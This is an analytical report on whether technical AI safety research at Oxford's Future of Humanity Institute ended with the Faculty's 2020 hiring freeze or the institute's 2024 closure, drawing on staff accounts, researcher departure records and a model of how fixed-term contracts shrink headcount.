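# When technical AI safety research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ended: the 2020 hiring freeze or the 2024 closure

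## The institute, its technical research and the two dates

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do irreversible harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty), and its hiring and grants had to pass through the Faculty's administration. FHI was also one of the first places to employ people to work on technical AI safety, the mathematics and engineering of getting a capable AI system to do what people intend and stay under their control.

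FHI's technical AI safety research could be dated as ending in 2020, when the Faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, or in 2024, when the institute closed. Between those years FHI still had offices, a director and researchers, though the staff shrank. If the technical research had already stopped by 2021 or 2022, the closure ended other work and 2024 is the wrong date. If it continued until 2024, a university group can evidently keep such work going for years without normal hiring, and the freeze explains less than it first seems to.

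### From human enhancement to AI safety

Anders Sandberg wrote the fullest history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), as it closed. He was among Bostrom's first hires and stayed to the end, and he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. He writes that FHI started as a three-year project with money from James Martin, a wealthy technology entrepreneur. It had three salaried researchers besides the director, and they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because they could get grants for it.

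FHI's work on AI grew out of a book Bostrom began in 2009 about existential risks, meaning risks that could kill off humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest, and a study group formed around the drafts. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, where an early manuscript circulated among the guests. According to Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong joined as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Sandberg also lists a 2010 technical report by Armstrong, so the work is slightly older than the posts. The book appeared in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, became a bestseller, and attracted donors. In 2015 FHI researchers won $1.8 million in the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and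 Cari Tuna, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

Just before the pandemic the Future of Humanity Institute had around 40 staff, but technical safety research was always a small part of its work. In an advert for a technical research fellow that closed on 30 April 2018, the institute said it had three researchers working on technical AI safety besides Bostrom. More people took part in the work, because the institute ran a joint seminar on the subject with Google DeepMind and took PhD students in machine learning as interns. Still, with so few core researchers, one resignation could end a line of research while the institute as a whole looked healthy.

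### What counted as technical

Sandberg's report and the list of key papers that the Future of Humanity Institute placed on its website alongside its closure statement give the main research lines, a research line being a series of studies on one safety question by the same people or their direct collaborators:

- Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied how people could safely use an "oracle", an isolated AI that only answers questions.
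- Armstrong looked for ways to make an AI indifferent to particular events, so that it would have no reason to cause or prevent them.
- Armstrong and various co-authors also worked on corrigibility and interruptibility, that is, on agents that do not resist when people correct them or switch them off.
- Owain Evans and co-authors worked on inverse reinforcement learning, a method by which a system infers what people want from how they behave.
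- Evans and others studied human oversight during reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), with a person stepping in to block dangerous actions while the system learns.
- Eric Drexler, an engineer better known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that companies could supply very advanced AI as a collection of services for particular tasks, with little need for a single agent that has goals of its own.
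- Evans later turned to truthfulness, and with two of FHI's junior research scholars he helped create a test of it that major developers still used in 2024, according to Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

Sandberg mentions theoretical work based on decision theory as well, but names no papers for it.

Each of these lines of research proposes or tests a way of building or controlling an AI system. The institute's governance researchers, led by Allan Dafoe from 2017, instead studied what governments, companies and international bodies should do about AI. The biosecurity team worked on dangerous pathogens and, from 2020, on Covid-19. The philosophers wrote about existential risk, moral uncertainty and the ethics of the far future.

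Which research counts as technical is less clear than this suggests, and the answer affects the date. The institute's farewell page lists eight key papers under "AI Safety". Two are surveys of when experts expected AI to reach certain abilities, and one is Bostrom's philosophical argument about the motives a superintelligent agent would have. None of these three offers a way to build or control anything. The latest of the other five, from 2021, is about "developing and governing" AI that does not lie, so it is partly a governance paper. If it is excluded, the newest technical entry is Drexler's 2019 report, from before the freeze. The list is only a selection, however, so it cannot settle when technical publication stopped.

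### From the 2018 grant to the closure

The closure statement gives three dates for the end of FHI: the start of the freeze in 2020, the Faculty's decision in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the closure itself. The best source besides Sandberg for what happened in between is the journalist Tom Ough, who interviewed many of the people involved. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025), a chapter of his book on attempts to prevent catastrophes, gives several months and names that the institute's own accounts leave out.

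| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy makes its £13.3 million grant. FHI opens the Research Scholars Programme, which gives junior researchers two-year posts, and a scholarship scheme for Oxford doctoral (DPhil) students. It advertises for technical AI safety researchers. | Sandberg; Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2019 | In an internal brainstorm about threats to the institute, staff already name a hiring freeze. Littlegate House, its office, is at its most crowded in October. | Ough; Sandberg |
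| 2020 | The Faculty freezes hiring and fundraising. Ough places this late in the year. | Future of Humanity Institute; Ough |
| 2021 | The governance team leaves the university and becomes the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI moves to new offices at Trajan House. In August Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigns. | Sandberg; Ough |
| June 2022 | Tanya Singh, a senior administrator, leaves. Headcount is back to its 2017 level. | Ough |
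| 2023 | In January an offensive email about race that Bostrom had sent in 1996 becomes public, and the university suspends him while it investigates. He returns to his duties in August. | Ough |
| Late 2023 | The Faculty decides not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. | Future of Humanity Institute |
| March 2024 | A university IT worker tells Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, that FHI is closing and that he must return his computer. | Ough |
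| 16 April 2024 | The university closes FHI. | Future of Humanity Institute |

Exactly when the restrictions began, and why the Faculty imposed them, is disputed. Ough writes that negotiation occasionally eased the freeze.

The 2022 entry records a fall in headcount to the 2017 level. FHI had been big enough at that size to keep several lines of technical safety research going. 2017 was a productive year for that research, and Sandberg cites three papers and texts by Evans and his co-authors from that year alone. Whether the research could continue in 2022 depended on who was left, which total headcount doesn't show.

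The Future of Humanity Institute also advertised for a postdoctoral scientist for technical safety work, with a closing date of "Thursday 10 January 2018". But 10 January was a Wednesday in 2018 and a Thursday in 2019, so either the weekday or the year is wrong. If the year is wrong, the institute was still recruiting for technical work about a year before the freeze.

### Four things "ended" can mean

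Someone who claims that FHI's technical research ended in a particular year may have any of four events in mind:

1. The institute stopped recruiting for the research line.
2. The line's main researcher left.
3. The last paper with an FHI affiliation appeared.
4. Nobody anywhere pursued the question any more.

The end of recruitment is most directly connected to the freeze, but it can come years before the work stops, because existing staff carry on. A departure is usually easy to date, but it can mislead, since a researcher may keep collaborating from outside, and FHI had research associates, such as the economist Robin Hanson, whose main jobs were elsewhere. Papers appear after the work is done, so a study finished in 2020 may come out in 2021 or 2022 with an Oxford address, after its author has moved. Whether research on a question has ended everywhere concerns the whole field, and an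 institute can close while that research continues elsewhere.

Drexler's research on AI services can defensibly be said to have ended in 2019, 2020 or 2024, or not to have ended, depending on the definition. His report came out in 2019 and is his last paper on AI in the institute's list of key papers. Recruitment for all research, including his, stopped in 2020 at the latest, apart from any exceptions the institute could negotiate. Ough writes that Drexler stayed "until the very end", which means 2024. Work on the same question, or at least on related ones, outlasted the institute. Sandberg points to an online follow-up whose title marks four years since the report, and Ough writes that Drexler continues to work on AI governance and strategy, which is close to the old subject but not identical.

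Of the four possible end points, the departure of the main researcher and the last affiliated paper are the most useful for judging the freeze's effect. A hiring freeze stops recruitment by definition, so using the end of recruitment as the end date would automatically make the freeze the cause. Using the date when the whole field stopped studying a question would make what happened to FHI irrelevant.

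### Pushed out, or not replaced

Sandberg writes that the freeze eventually led to the loss of lead researchers and, above all, junior ones. The freeze may have led researchers to accept offers elsewhere sooner, because they wanted to build a team or saw no future in the job. Or they may have left when they would have anyway, and the freeze prevented FHI from replacing them. It is also possible that the freeze made little difference to the technical work, because both the researchers and the questions they worked on were moving to other organisations in those years regardless of what the Faculty did.

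The institute's contracts make this hard to work out. FHI mostly hired on fixed terms of two or three years, and its *Senior Research Scholar* job description, for the scholars' programme, gives 24 months. Sandberg defends the practice, saying that firing people at Oxford was basically impossible, so short terms were the only way to take a chance on someone. He estimates that maybe 30% of the people FHI hired were offered an extension. At that rate, if ten researchers started on two-year contracts and nobody joined after them, at most three would remain after two years. If the same share held for the next round, one would remain after four years. The number of researchers could fall this way even if nobody was unhappy or had heard of the freeze.

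These numbers are rough. Sandberg's 30% is a recollection that covers all hires, while senior people such as Drexler and Toby Ord stayed for many years. The rate may also have changed in either direction after 2020. FHI had good reason to keep its staff because it could not recruit, but if the Faculty refused extensions, people would have been forced out. Some people seem to have received extensions. Ough gives 2018 to 2023 as the years of Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's Covid-19 forecasting project, and that is longer than a single contract of the usual length.

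High turnover also means that departures in 2021 and 2022 are, taken alone, weak evidence against the Faculty. Even in a good year, about seven in ten new hires would have been due to leave after one contract. The change in 2020 was that hiring nearly stopped. Without the freeze, a given researcher might have left in the same month, but someone else might have been hired to take over the topic. The freeze could therefore have ended the research even if it drove away hardly anyone.

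The governance team is the clearest case of researchers being pushed out, since Sandberg says explicitly that it left in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions. It left as a group, kept its subject and leadership, and flourished. But it was FHI's largest team and could become an organisation of its own. Its experience is poor evidence about the three or four technical researchers, who had separate projects.

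The explanations predict different things. If the freeze pushed technical researchers out, they should have left before their contracts expired, taken up the same questions elsewhere, and named the restrictions as a reason. If it only kept FHI from replacing them, they should have left roughly when their contracts expired, leaving vacancies that the institute had the money to fill. Sandberg reports that a large part of the £13.3 million grant did go unspent, which he blames on both the freeze and the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring. If the timing was a coincidence, similar groups without a hiring freeze should have lost technical researchers at about the same rate, and FHI would have struggled to find successors even with permission to hire.

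## What the institute, the university and former staff said

People who worked at FHI supplied nearly all the public testimony about the freeze. Sandberg gave the institute's own version in his final report and added a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024). Ough interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg and many of their colleagues, some of whom he leaves unnamed, for a November 2024 article in the magazine *Asterisk*. He quotes several more of them in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough 2025), the book that contains the longer version. Two former administrators, Carrick Flynn and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, gave nearly opposite verdicts when they commented on a post that shared Sandberg's report. The post was on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Oxford has published one short statement.

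FHI's closure notice also dates the start of the freeze to 2020, but its sentence about the freeze is identical to the one in Sandberg's report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Ough's interviews are more independent because he spoke both to people who had fallen out with Bostrom and to people who admired him, though he also drew on Sandberg.

### Three dates for the freeze

Sandberg writes that the Faculty imposed the freeze starting in 2020 but gives no month. Ough places it in late 2020 and adds that it came as a shock to FHI. Some outside observers have dated it to 2021.

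These dates can describe different stages of one process, because people notice a freeze some time after it is decided. Outsiders could see little in 2020, when most staff were working from home and the biosecurity team was busy with Covid-19. In 2021 the freeze kept FHI from taking on new research scholars, and outsiders saw the governance team leave and Cotton-Barratt resign, so anyone judging by departures would naturally give 2021 as the date.

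It is less clear how much trouble there was before 2020. Sandberg once writes of "hiring freezes", which may mean separate freezes or one freeze that the Faculty relaxed and then reimposed. The second reading would fit the occasional negotiated thaws that Ough reports. Several of Ough's interviewees said that relations got worse in 2018, when Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty. Bostrom remembers 2019 and 2020 as a time of new rules and procedures, which he thinks the Faculty introduced to slow FHI down.

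The internal brainstorm of 2019 points the same way, but the evidence is ambiguous. The FHI veteran who described it to Ough said that many staff had suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and gave "the hiring freeze" as an example. If staff used those words in 2019, some kind of freeze already existed. But the veteran was speaking years later and may have applied the name to something that staff only feared in 2019. Staff were shocked in late 2020, which fits the second reading better.

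Kulveit wanted to extend his team's Covid-19 forecasts to the whole world in time to warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have spent it on outside software engineers. This must have happened before the second wave, so probably before the date Ough gives for the freeze. Kulveit blamed the slow pace at which universities process grants compared with the speed of the crisis, and he didn't mention a ban.

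Judging by these accounts, hiring and fundraising were probably slow and contested from about 2018 or 2019. The Faculty formally restricted both in 2020, most likely late in the year, and outsiders saw the result in 2021. For about two years after the large 2018 grant, then, FHI had money and could recruit, though slowly. If its technical team stayed small through those years, the freeze can't be the reason.

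Someone who joined in autumn 2020 on a two-year contract could stay until autumn 2022 without an extension, and someone on a three-year contract until autumn 2023. Technical work by such a person in 2022 would therefore not show that the freeze was harmless.

### Was it a pandemic measure?

In spring 2020, British universities expected heavy losses, and many restricted recruitment to save money. If Oxford did the same and its rule covered FHI, some of what staff remember as the Faculty's freeze may have been a university-wide economy measure. Ough's wording is consistent with this, since he writes that the university imposed the freeze, whereas Sandberg blames the Faculty. The difference may just be loose phrasing.

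A general rule can't explain the whole freeze, though. FHI was barred from fundraising as well as hiring, and a university short of money has no reason to stop a research group from raising its own. The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on the post about Sandberg's report, called a freeze on fundraising "extremely unusual". The restrictions also outlasted the pandemic. Ough describes them as still painful after FHI's staff had reassembled at Trajan House, and neither he nor Sandberg says when they ended.

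The Global Priorities Institute, a younger group in the same Faculty, also studied large questions about the future and outlasted FHI. This further suggests that the Faculty had a particular problem with FHI, but it doesn't show that the other institute was hiring freely in 2020.

The negotiated exceptions don't help to decide the matter, because a pandemic rule would have had exceptions too.

A university-wide restriction could still have overlapped with the Faculty's freeze in 2020 and 2021. That might explain the gap between Sandberg's date and Ough's, though this is a guess. Staff may have thought a halt in the spring was a pandemic measure and learned only later in the year that theirs was different. Oxford's recruitment rules for those years and the Faculty's letters to FHI would settle the question, but none of the witnesses quotes either. If a university-wide rule would have blocked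 a technical hire in 2020 anyway, the Faculty's freeze made a difference only once that rule lapsed or would have allowed the hire.

### Complaints about the Faculty

FHI staff had a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Sandberg explains that it took that many emails to get one small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty after the funder and the university had both approved it. Flynn later wrote that the emails were his, that the number was no exaggeration, and that "FHI died because Oxford killed it."

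Sandberg called the institute's last years a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy. He and Bostrom both say that the institute wanted to move quickly and clashed with a Faculty that did not. Bostrom told Ough that the Faculty thought of hiring as finding someone to teach ancient philosophy and then, when that person retired forty years later, finding another. FHI wanted to recruit for whatever question looked most important at the time, and to work with companies and hold conferences without asking permission at each step. A former member of Bostrom's team said that the institute once lost a new hire because the Faculty was slow.

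The complaint most relevant to technical research is one Sandberg makes in passing, that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. The Faculty's rules also favoured people with conventional academic careers, in practice postdocs from elite universities. Sandberg is discussing staff diversity and doesn't mention AI safety, but the people who could lead technical safety work were mostly computer scientists, mathematicians and engineers, and few of them would have had a philosophy department as their academic home. FHI also had to follow Oxford's salary scales, as Ough notes, while competing with AI companies for some of the same people.

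These obstacles would have made it hard to recruit a senior technical researcher in 2019, before the freeze, and would have remained if the Faculty had lifted the freeze in 2021. Lifting it would have let FHI advertise again for the kind of junior posts it had always filled, but would not by itself have let FHI replace a senior researcher like Evans with someone of the same standing.

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the hiring freeze, the fundraising freeze and the other restrictions were meant to throttle the institute. Their agreement is good evidence of how the restrictions felt but weak evidence of what the Faculty intended, because none of them could see its deliberations. One of them wondered whether philosophers were jealous of FHI's status, and an academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers didn't seem to have much regard for the place.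 Neither remark describes an actual decision, and overwork could also explain why it took 308 emails to release a grant.

FHI tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. This seems to have backfired, as staff told Ough that Oxford reacted badly to the request. Ough doesn't date the request precisely, so it could have been a cause of the freeze or a response to it.

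### Complaints about FHI

Some of the least flattering evidence about FHI comes from its own people. Ough collected examples of small things that irritated the university, such as staff using Gmail instead of Outlook and travelling without filling in risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the Faculty paying the monthly charges. These incidents would not justify a four-year freeze on their own, but they suggest how a Faculty office might have come to see FHI as a group that made work for other people and didn't apologise for it.

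Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the Faculty on FHI's behalf for four years, went much further. Commenting on the post about Sandberg's report, he said he expected that "garden variety incompetence" by Bostrom in managing the relationship was the single biggest contributor to the outcome. He said the breakdown had not been one-sided when he was there, and he thought he had partly rescued relations with the Faculty and with the Oxford Martin School, at least for a time. He also disliked the institute's habit of praising administrators for working dangerously long hours instead of fixing the arrangements that made such hours necessary. Flynn said reports of 21- and 22-hour days were accurate, but he saw those hours as what the staff had to do to keep FHI alive against Oxford's obstruction.

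Flynn and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that by the time of the freeze there was animosity on both sides and that it might have been too late to repair, but he claims someone could have prevented this in the early years. He left before the freeze and phrased his judgement of Bostrom's part as a prediction, so he is partly extending his own experience to the period after he left. But he had tried the alternative, and by his account it worked for a while.

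Sandberg says some of the same things more gently. In the final report, under the heading "Where we failed", he writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the Faculty, and that it several times made serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how they would sound. He also thinks FHI kept the informal management of a small group for too long as it grew. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he compares Oxford to a coral reef full of holes where odd fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that outgrew its hole. These passages deserve more weight than his complaints about emails, because people seldom volunteer failings that weaken their own side's case.

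Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter is the only document from the freeze years that anyone outside FHI has described in detail. He addressed it to Bostrom in August 2021, shared it with staff and some of the institute's allies, and showed it to Ough in 2024. Ough calls the tone gentle and the substance serious. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom as an intellectual leader but wrote that he delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university.

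The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom called it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and said it set FHI back administratively by about a year. If he was right, the institute still had administrative progress to lose in August 2021 and was still hoping to regain its freedom to hire. The letter's date is an advantage as evidence of cause, because most of the other witnesses spoke after the closure, when they knew the outcome and had had time to settle on an explanation.

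Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's autocratic leadership had overridden signs that things were going wrong. She said stubbornness might suit a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a deeply political setting. She also thinks much of FHI's research was low quality, so she had less reason than most to defend the institute or mourn it.

Both sets of complaints may well be true. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the Faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". If he was right, the Faculty had less to gain from tolerating FHI than the size of FHI's grants would suggest, and FHI had few ways to regain the goodwill it lost with each careless act.

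If Bostrom's neglect was the main cause, another director, or a strong deputy who dealt with the Faculty every month, might have kept permission to hire, and FHI could have continued within the university. If the Faculty was unable or unwilling to run a large institute of non-philosophers, more attention to the Faculty would only have delayed the freeze. Ó hÉigeartaigh temporarily repaired the relationship, which favours the first explanation, though FHI was much smaller then.

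### What Oxford said

In a three-sentence statement on the closure, Oxford said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It said it recognised the institute's important contribution to an emerging field, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue this work. The university did not mention the freeze or say why FHI did not fit its structures. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it replied with the same statement. Timpson declined to comment.

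The only specific reason comes second-hand from Bostrom, who reported that the university said it did not have the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Ough adds that Oxford has not contradicted this account, which is weaker than confirming it.

Lack of capacity is quite a believable explanation for the freeze. Ough writes that FHI had grown larger than the Faculty that housed it, and that most of its staff were not philosophers. Sandberg, who had no wish to make excuses for the Faculty, accepts that its hiring capacity was limited. An office set up to replace an occasional lecturer could well have struggled with a large institute whose contracts kept running out.

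The same reason is less convincing for 2024, when FHI was a fraction of its former size and needed far less administration. According to Ough, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, with entirely new staff, within four months of the closure. The burden may have come mostly from years of friction rather than headcount, or the new lab may have been easier to manage, but either explanation is close to saying that the Faculty no longer wanted to deal with FHI.

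FHI's senior staff had also discussed moving the institute to the Faculty of Physics, which would have relieved the Faculty of Philosophy of the workload. They suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the plan, but Ough reports no evidence beyond the suspicion. If the faculty did sabotage it, lack of capacity can't have been its only concern.

Bostrom was suspended in 2023, after the governance team and Cotton-Barratt had left and the headcount had fallen, so the old email can't have caused the freeze or the departures that followed it in 2021 and 2022. It probably made recovery harder. The university forbade Bostrom to contact colleagues or do any FHI business while it investigated, and staff told Ough that the university would not discuss the institute's future with them because that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 a university representative wrote to Bostrom that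 the investigators did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, but the institute still closed in 2024. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had influenced the decision to close FHI and the university told him it had not.

### What the witnesses say about technical research

These accounts mostly describe the institute as a whole, and technical safety researchers were a small part of it. Sandberg doesn't say what the researchers lost to the freeze had worked on. When he describes the final years, he mentions the pandemic work, advice to governments, his own project on the limits of what civilisations can achieve, and a new programme on whether AI systems might be sentient, but no technical AI safety project. His account is short, so the omission proves little, although he had good reason to show that the institute stayed productive to the end. The programme on AI sentience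 shows that FHI could still begin new work in these years.

In a bracketed remark in *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg says that the turnover from short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". This supports the idea that the freeze did its damage by stopping the institute from replacing people who left. In the final report he says that the freeze "led to" the departures, which sounds more as if it drove people out. He may well have meant both. Neither passage mentions the technical group specifically, but nothing suggests that its members had longer contracts than their colleagues.

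Hammond, who joined before the freeze and was still there at the end, is the closest to a witness from the technical side. He remembered the mood in the summer of 2022 as "pretty buoyant". Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, was planning to give large sums to causes like FHI's that year, and staff were travelling back and forth to the Bahamas to see him. His business collapsed that autumn.

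Describing the period when seminars were tailing off and a part-time administrator was covering a fraction of Singh's old hours, Ough quotes Hammond as saying that FHI seemed to be "dying a slow death". Singh called it "death by a thousand paper cuts".

Hammond describes a slow death and recalls good spirits almost two years into the freeze, so his account is hard to use as evidence that FHI's research stopped in 2020. It fits a gradual decline better, with the worst of it after the middle of 2022. But Ough doesn't say what Hammond was working on, who paid him or whether he had colleagues in the same field. The presence of one AI researcher in 2024 doesn't show that any of the older research lines was still running.

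There is almost no comment from the people who ran those lines. Ough writes about Armstrong, Evans and Drexler but quotes none of them on the freeze. He reports that Armstrong later co-founded a start-up that is trying to build fundamentally safe AI, and is its chief mathematician. Ough does not say when or why Armstrong left the institute. Armstrong could equally have left because of the freeze or because he thought a company was a better place for the work.

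## Staff and funding records

The people who ran FHI's technical research have said little publicly about the freeze, so the best evidence about them is when they joined, when they left and where they went. These records are incomplete. Sandberg gives several arrival dates and Ough a few departures. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* adds the months when some people arrived, and Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists his posts up to that year. For the others there are short biographies written for other purposes, at least one of which gives a wrong date.

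The table covers nine people who worked on technical AI safety at FHI or close to it.

| Left | Researcher | Role at FHI | Arrived | Departure | Destination | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | Daniel Dewey | Technical AI safety researcher | 2012 | After September 2014, probably by 2018 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Before 2020 | Jan Leike | Machine learning research fellow | Spring 2016 | About the end of 2016 | DeepMind (company lab) | Unknown |
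| 2020 or later | Stuart Armstrong | Research fellow | September 2011 | Early 2022 | Aligned AI (start-up) | To develop and sell his own approach to alignment |
| 2020 or later | Owain Evans | Postdoc, then research scientist | 2015 | Between 2020 and 2022 | Ought and Truthful AI (non-profits) | Unknown |
| 2020 or later | Jan Kulveit | Led the Covid-19 forecasting project | 2018 | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
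| 2020 or later | Eric Drexler | Senior researcher | 2011 | 2024 | AI governance and strategy, employer unknown | Closure |
| 2020 or later | Lewis Hammond | AI researcher | 2019 | 2024 | Unknown | Closure |
| Unknown | Ryan Carey | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | Michael Cohen | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Departures before the freeze

Dewey was still raising money for FHI in September 2014, when he posted an appeal for donations on the online forum LessWrong. In spring 2018 FHI counted three technical researchers besides Bostrom. Armstrong, Evans and Drexler make three, so Dewey had probably left by then.

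The Future of Humanity Institute reported in its summer 2016 update that it had hired Jan Leike in the second quarter of that year. In a separate notice, the institute said he was working on a joint project with OpenAI and DeepMind on how a learning system behaves when its reward signal becomes rare or disappears because nobody is supervising it. He was also studying how different learning algorithms react when the reward itself changes, with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. MDWiki's *Jan Leike*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, describes the post as a six-month fellowship, after which he joined DeepMind to do empirical safety research. By the time of its *FHI Annual Review 2016*, the institute was calling him a research associate.

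Leike stayed connected to FHI after he moved to DeepMind. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, introduced him in March 2018 as both a DeepMind scientist and an FHI associate, and a photograph in Sandberg's report shows him at an AI safety discussion in FHI's seminar room two months earlier. FHI had lost a technical researcher to a company lab within a year of hiring him, about four years before the freeze. His projects were already joint with company researchers, and he could continue working on the subject after he moved.

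Short stays were also common among FHI's other fellows. Timelines Wiki lists both arrival and departure dates for five research fellows who worked on other subjects between 2006 and 2016, and none stayed longer than about two years. Nick Beckstead, for example, came in June 2013 and left in November 2014. The sample overrepresents short stays because it excludes people who were still at FHI when their entries were written. Still, researchers were leaving after a year or two when FHI could replace them.

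### Armstrong and Evans

Armstrong worked at FHI for more than ten years. ReligionLink's *Stuart Armstrong*, an entry in a directory of experts for journalists, dates his fellowship from 2020 to 2022. The start date is plainly wrong, but the entry may describe his last contract. If FHI renewed his fellowship for two years in 2020, he left roughly when it ran out rather than partway through. This is a guess from a single unreliable entry.

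Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit, according to the EA Forum. In *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, published that month, Armstrong (2022) wrote that he had come to think alignment could be solved through what he called value extrapolation, which means teaching a system to extend what people want to situations its training never covered. He planned to start by selling alignment as a service for AI systems of limited ability. Someone could have started a company for this reason without any trouble at Oxford. The freeze may still have made the decision easier, since a researcher who wanted to build a team around a new idea in early 2022 could hardly have done so at FHI.

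Evans's case is less clear because he left gradually. He came as a postdoc in 2015 and became a research scientist in 2017, which looks like a two-year contract followed by an extension. His University of Oxford staff profile, *Owain Evans*, lists him as the Alexander Tamas Research Scientist in Artificial Intelligence. FHI also had an Alexander Tamas Initiative on AI safety, so a donor probably paid for the post. From 2019 Evans was also a research scientist at Ought, a San Francisco non-profit, and that year he was a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley.

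According to *Owain Evans* on Kris Yotam's wiki, another copy of a Wikipedia article, Evans was based in Berkeley from 2022 and founded Truthful AI, a non-profit that studies truthfulness and deception in AI systems. When he gave a talk at the University of Toronto in 2022 or later, the organisers still introduced him as a research associate of FHI. He evidently moved from employee to associate after 2020, but the exact date is unknown.

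Evans's CV shows that his move towards California began in 2019, before the freeze. It also lists two grants from the Future of Life Institute, both held with Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-author on his work at Ought: $227,000 for 2015 to 2018 and $225,000 for 2018 to 2021. The second would have run out in 2021 whatever the Faculty did. The fundraising freeze would then have made it hard to bring a replacement grant to Oxford, so the freeze may have affected Evans more by limiting his funding than by limiting hiring.

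Armstrong and Evans both continued working on the same questions elsewhere, as would be expected if the freeze had pushed them out. But neither is known to have left before a contract expired or to have blamed the restrictions, which would be further signs that the freeze was the cause. More attractive opportunities outside the institute would also explain their continued work, and there is direct evidence that such opportunities attracted Evans before 2020.

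### The people who stayed

Drexler and Hammond remained until 2024, and Kulveit until 2023, so FHI could still extend some contracts during the freeze. Kulveit started in 2018, and even a three-year contract must have been extended in 2021 for him to stay. Hammond started in 2019, and a three-year contract would have ended in 2022, so the Faculty allowed an extension for him too if he was an employee. The Faculty began refusing all renewals in late 2023, three years after it stopped hiring.

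However, Hammond may not have been an employee. From 2018 FHI also paid for DPhil scholars, who had to apply to an Oxford doctoral programme before applying to FHI for funding. Sandberg says they came from nearly every academic division of the university and names engineering and computer science among their subjects. A scholar enrolled in one of those departments would not have needed the Faculty to offer or renew a job.

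The same uncertainty applies to Carey and Cohen. Evans lists Carey as a co-author on a 2018 technical report about predicting people's considered judgements, which connects him to FHI's work by then but doesn't show that he had a post there. Sandberg counts Cohen among the staff who addressed the UK parliament, but gives no year. If either was a scholar, FHI could have kept a technical researcher for years after the hiring freeze began.

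Only three of the nine have a known employer after FHI. Leike went to a company lab, Armstrong to a start-up and Evans to non-profits. None is known to have moved to another Oxford department, although Toby Ord, a philosopher, went to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance. Leike's move, the only one known to be to a company lab, happened before the freeze, so the records don't support the idea that the big AI companies emptied FHI's technical group after 2020. They can't refute it, because six destinations are missing or incomplete.

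### What short contracts do when hiring stops

FHI's fixed-term contracts lasted two or three years, and by Sandberg's rough estimate the institute extended the contracts of about 30% of the people it hired. These two figures are enough to estimate how fast it would have shrunk if nobody had resigned early or joined.

Suppose an institute has N staff on L-year contracts that end at an even rate, and a share e of people receive an extension. Each year, N/L contracts end and N(1 − e)/L people leave. With 40 staff, contracts of two and a half years and e = 0.3, 16 contracts end each year and about 11 people leave. After 18 months, 17 people have left and 23 remain. After 30 months, every original contract has ended and 12 people remain.

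| Contract length | People leaving each year | Staff after 18 months | Staff after 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 14 | 19 | 10 |
| 2.5 years | 11 | 23 | 12 |
| 3 years | 9 | 26 | 17 |

In the row for two-year contracts, the last figure allows for the earliest extensions, which also start to run out after two years. The freeze began in late 2020, so 18 months later was about June 2022 and 30 months later was the spring or summer of 2023.

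Without a freeze, the same people would leave on the same dates, but FHI would hire about 11 others each year and stay at 40. That is nearly one appointment a month just to keep its size, and each one had to go through the Faculty. The contract system therefore made FHI unusually dependent on the Faculty's goodwill. A department with permanent staff can get through a two-year hiring freeze with little damage, whereas FHI would lose about half its people.

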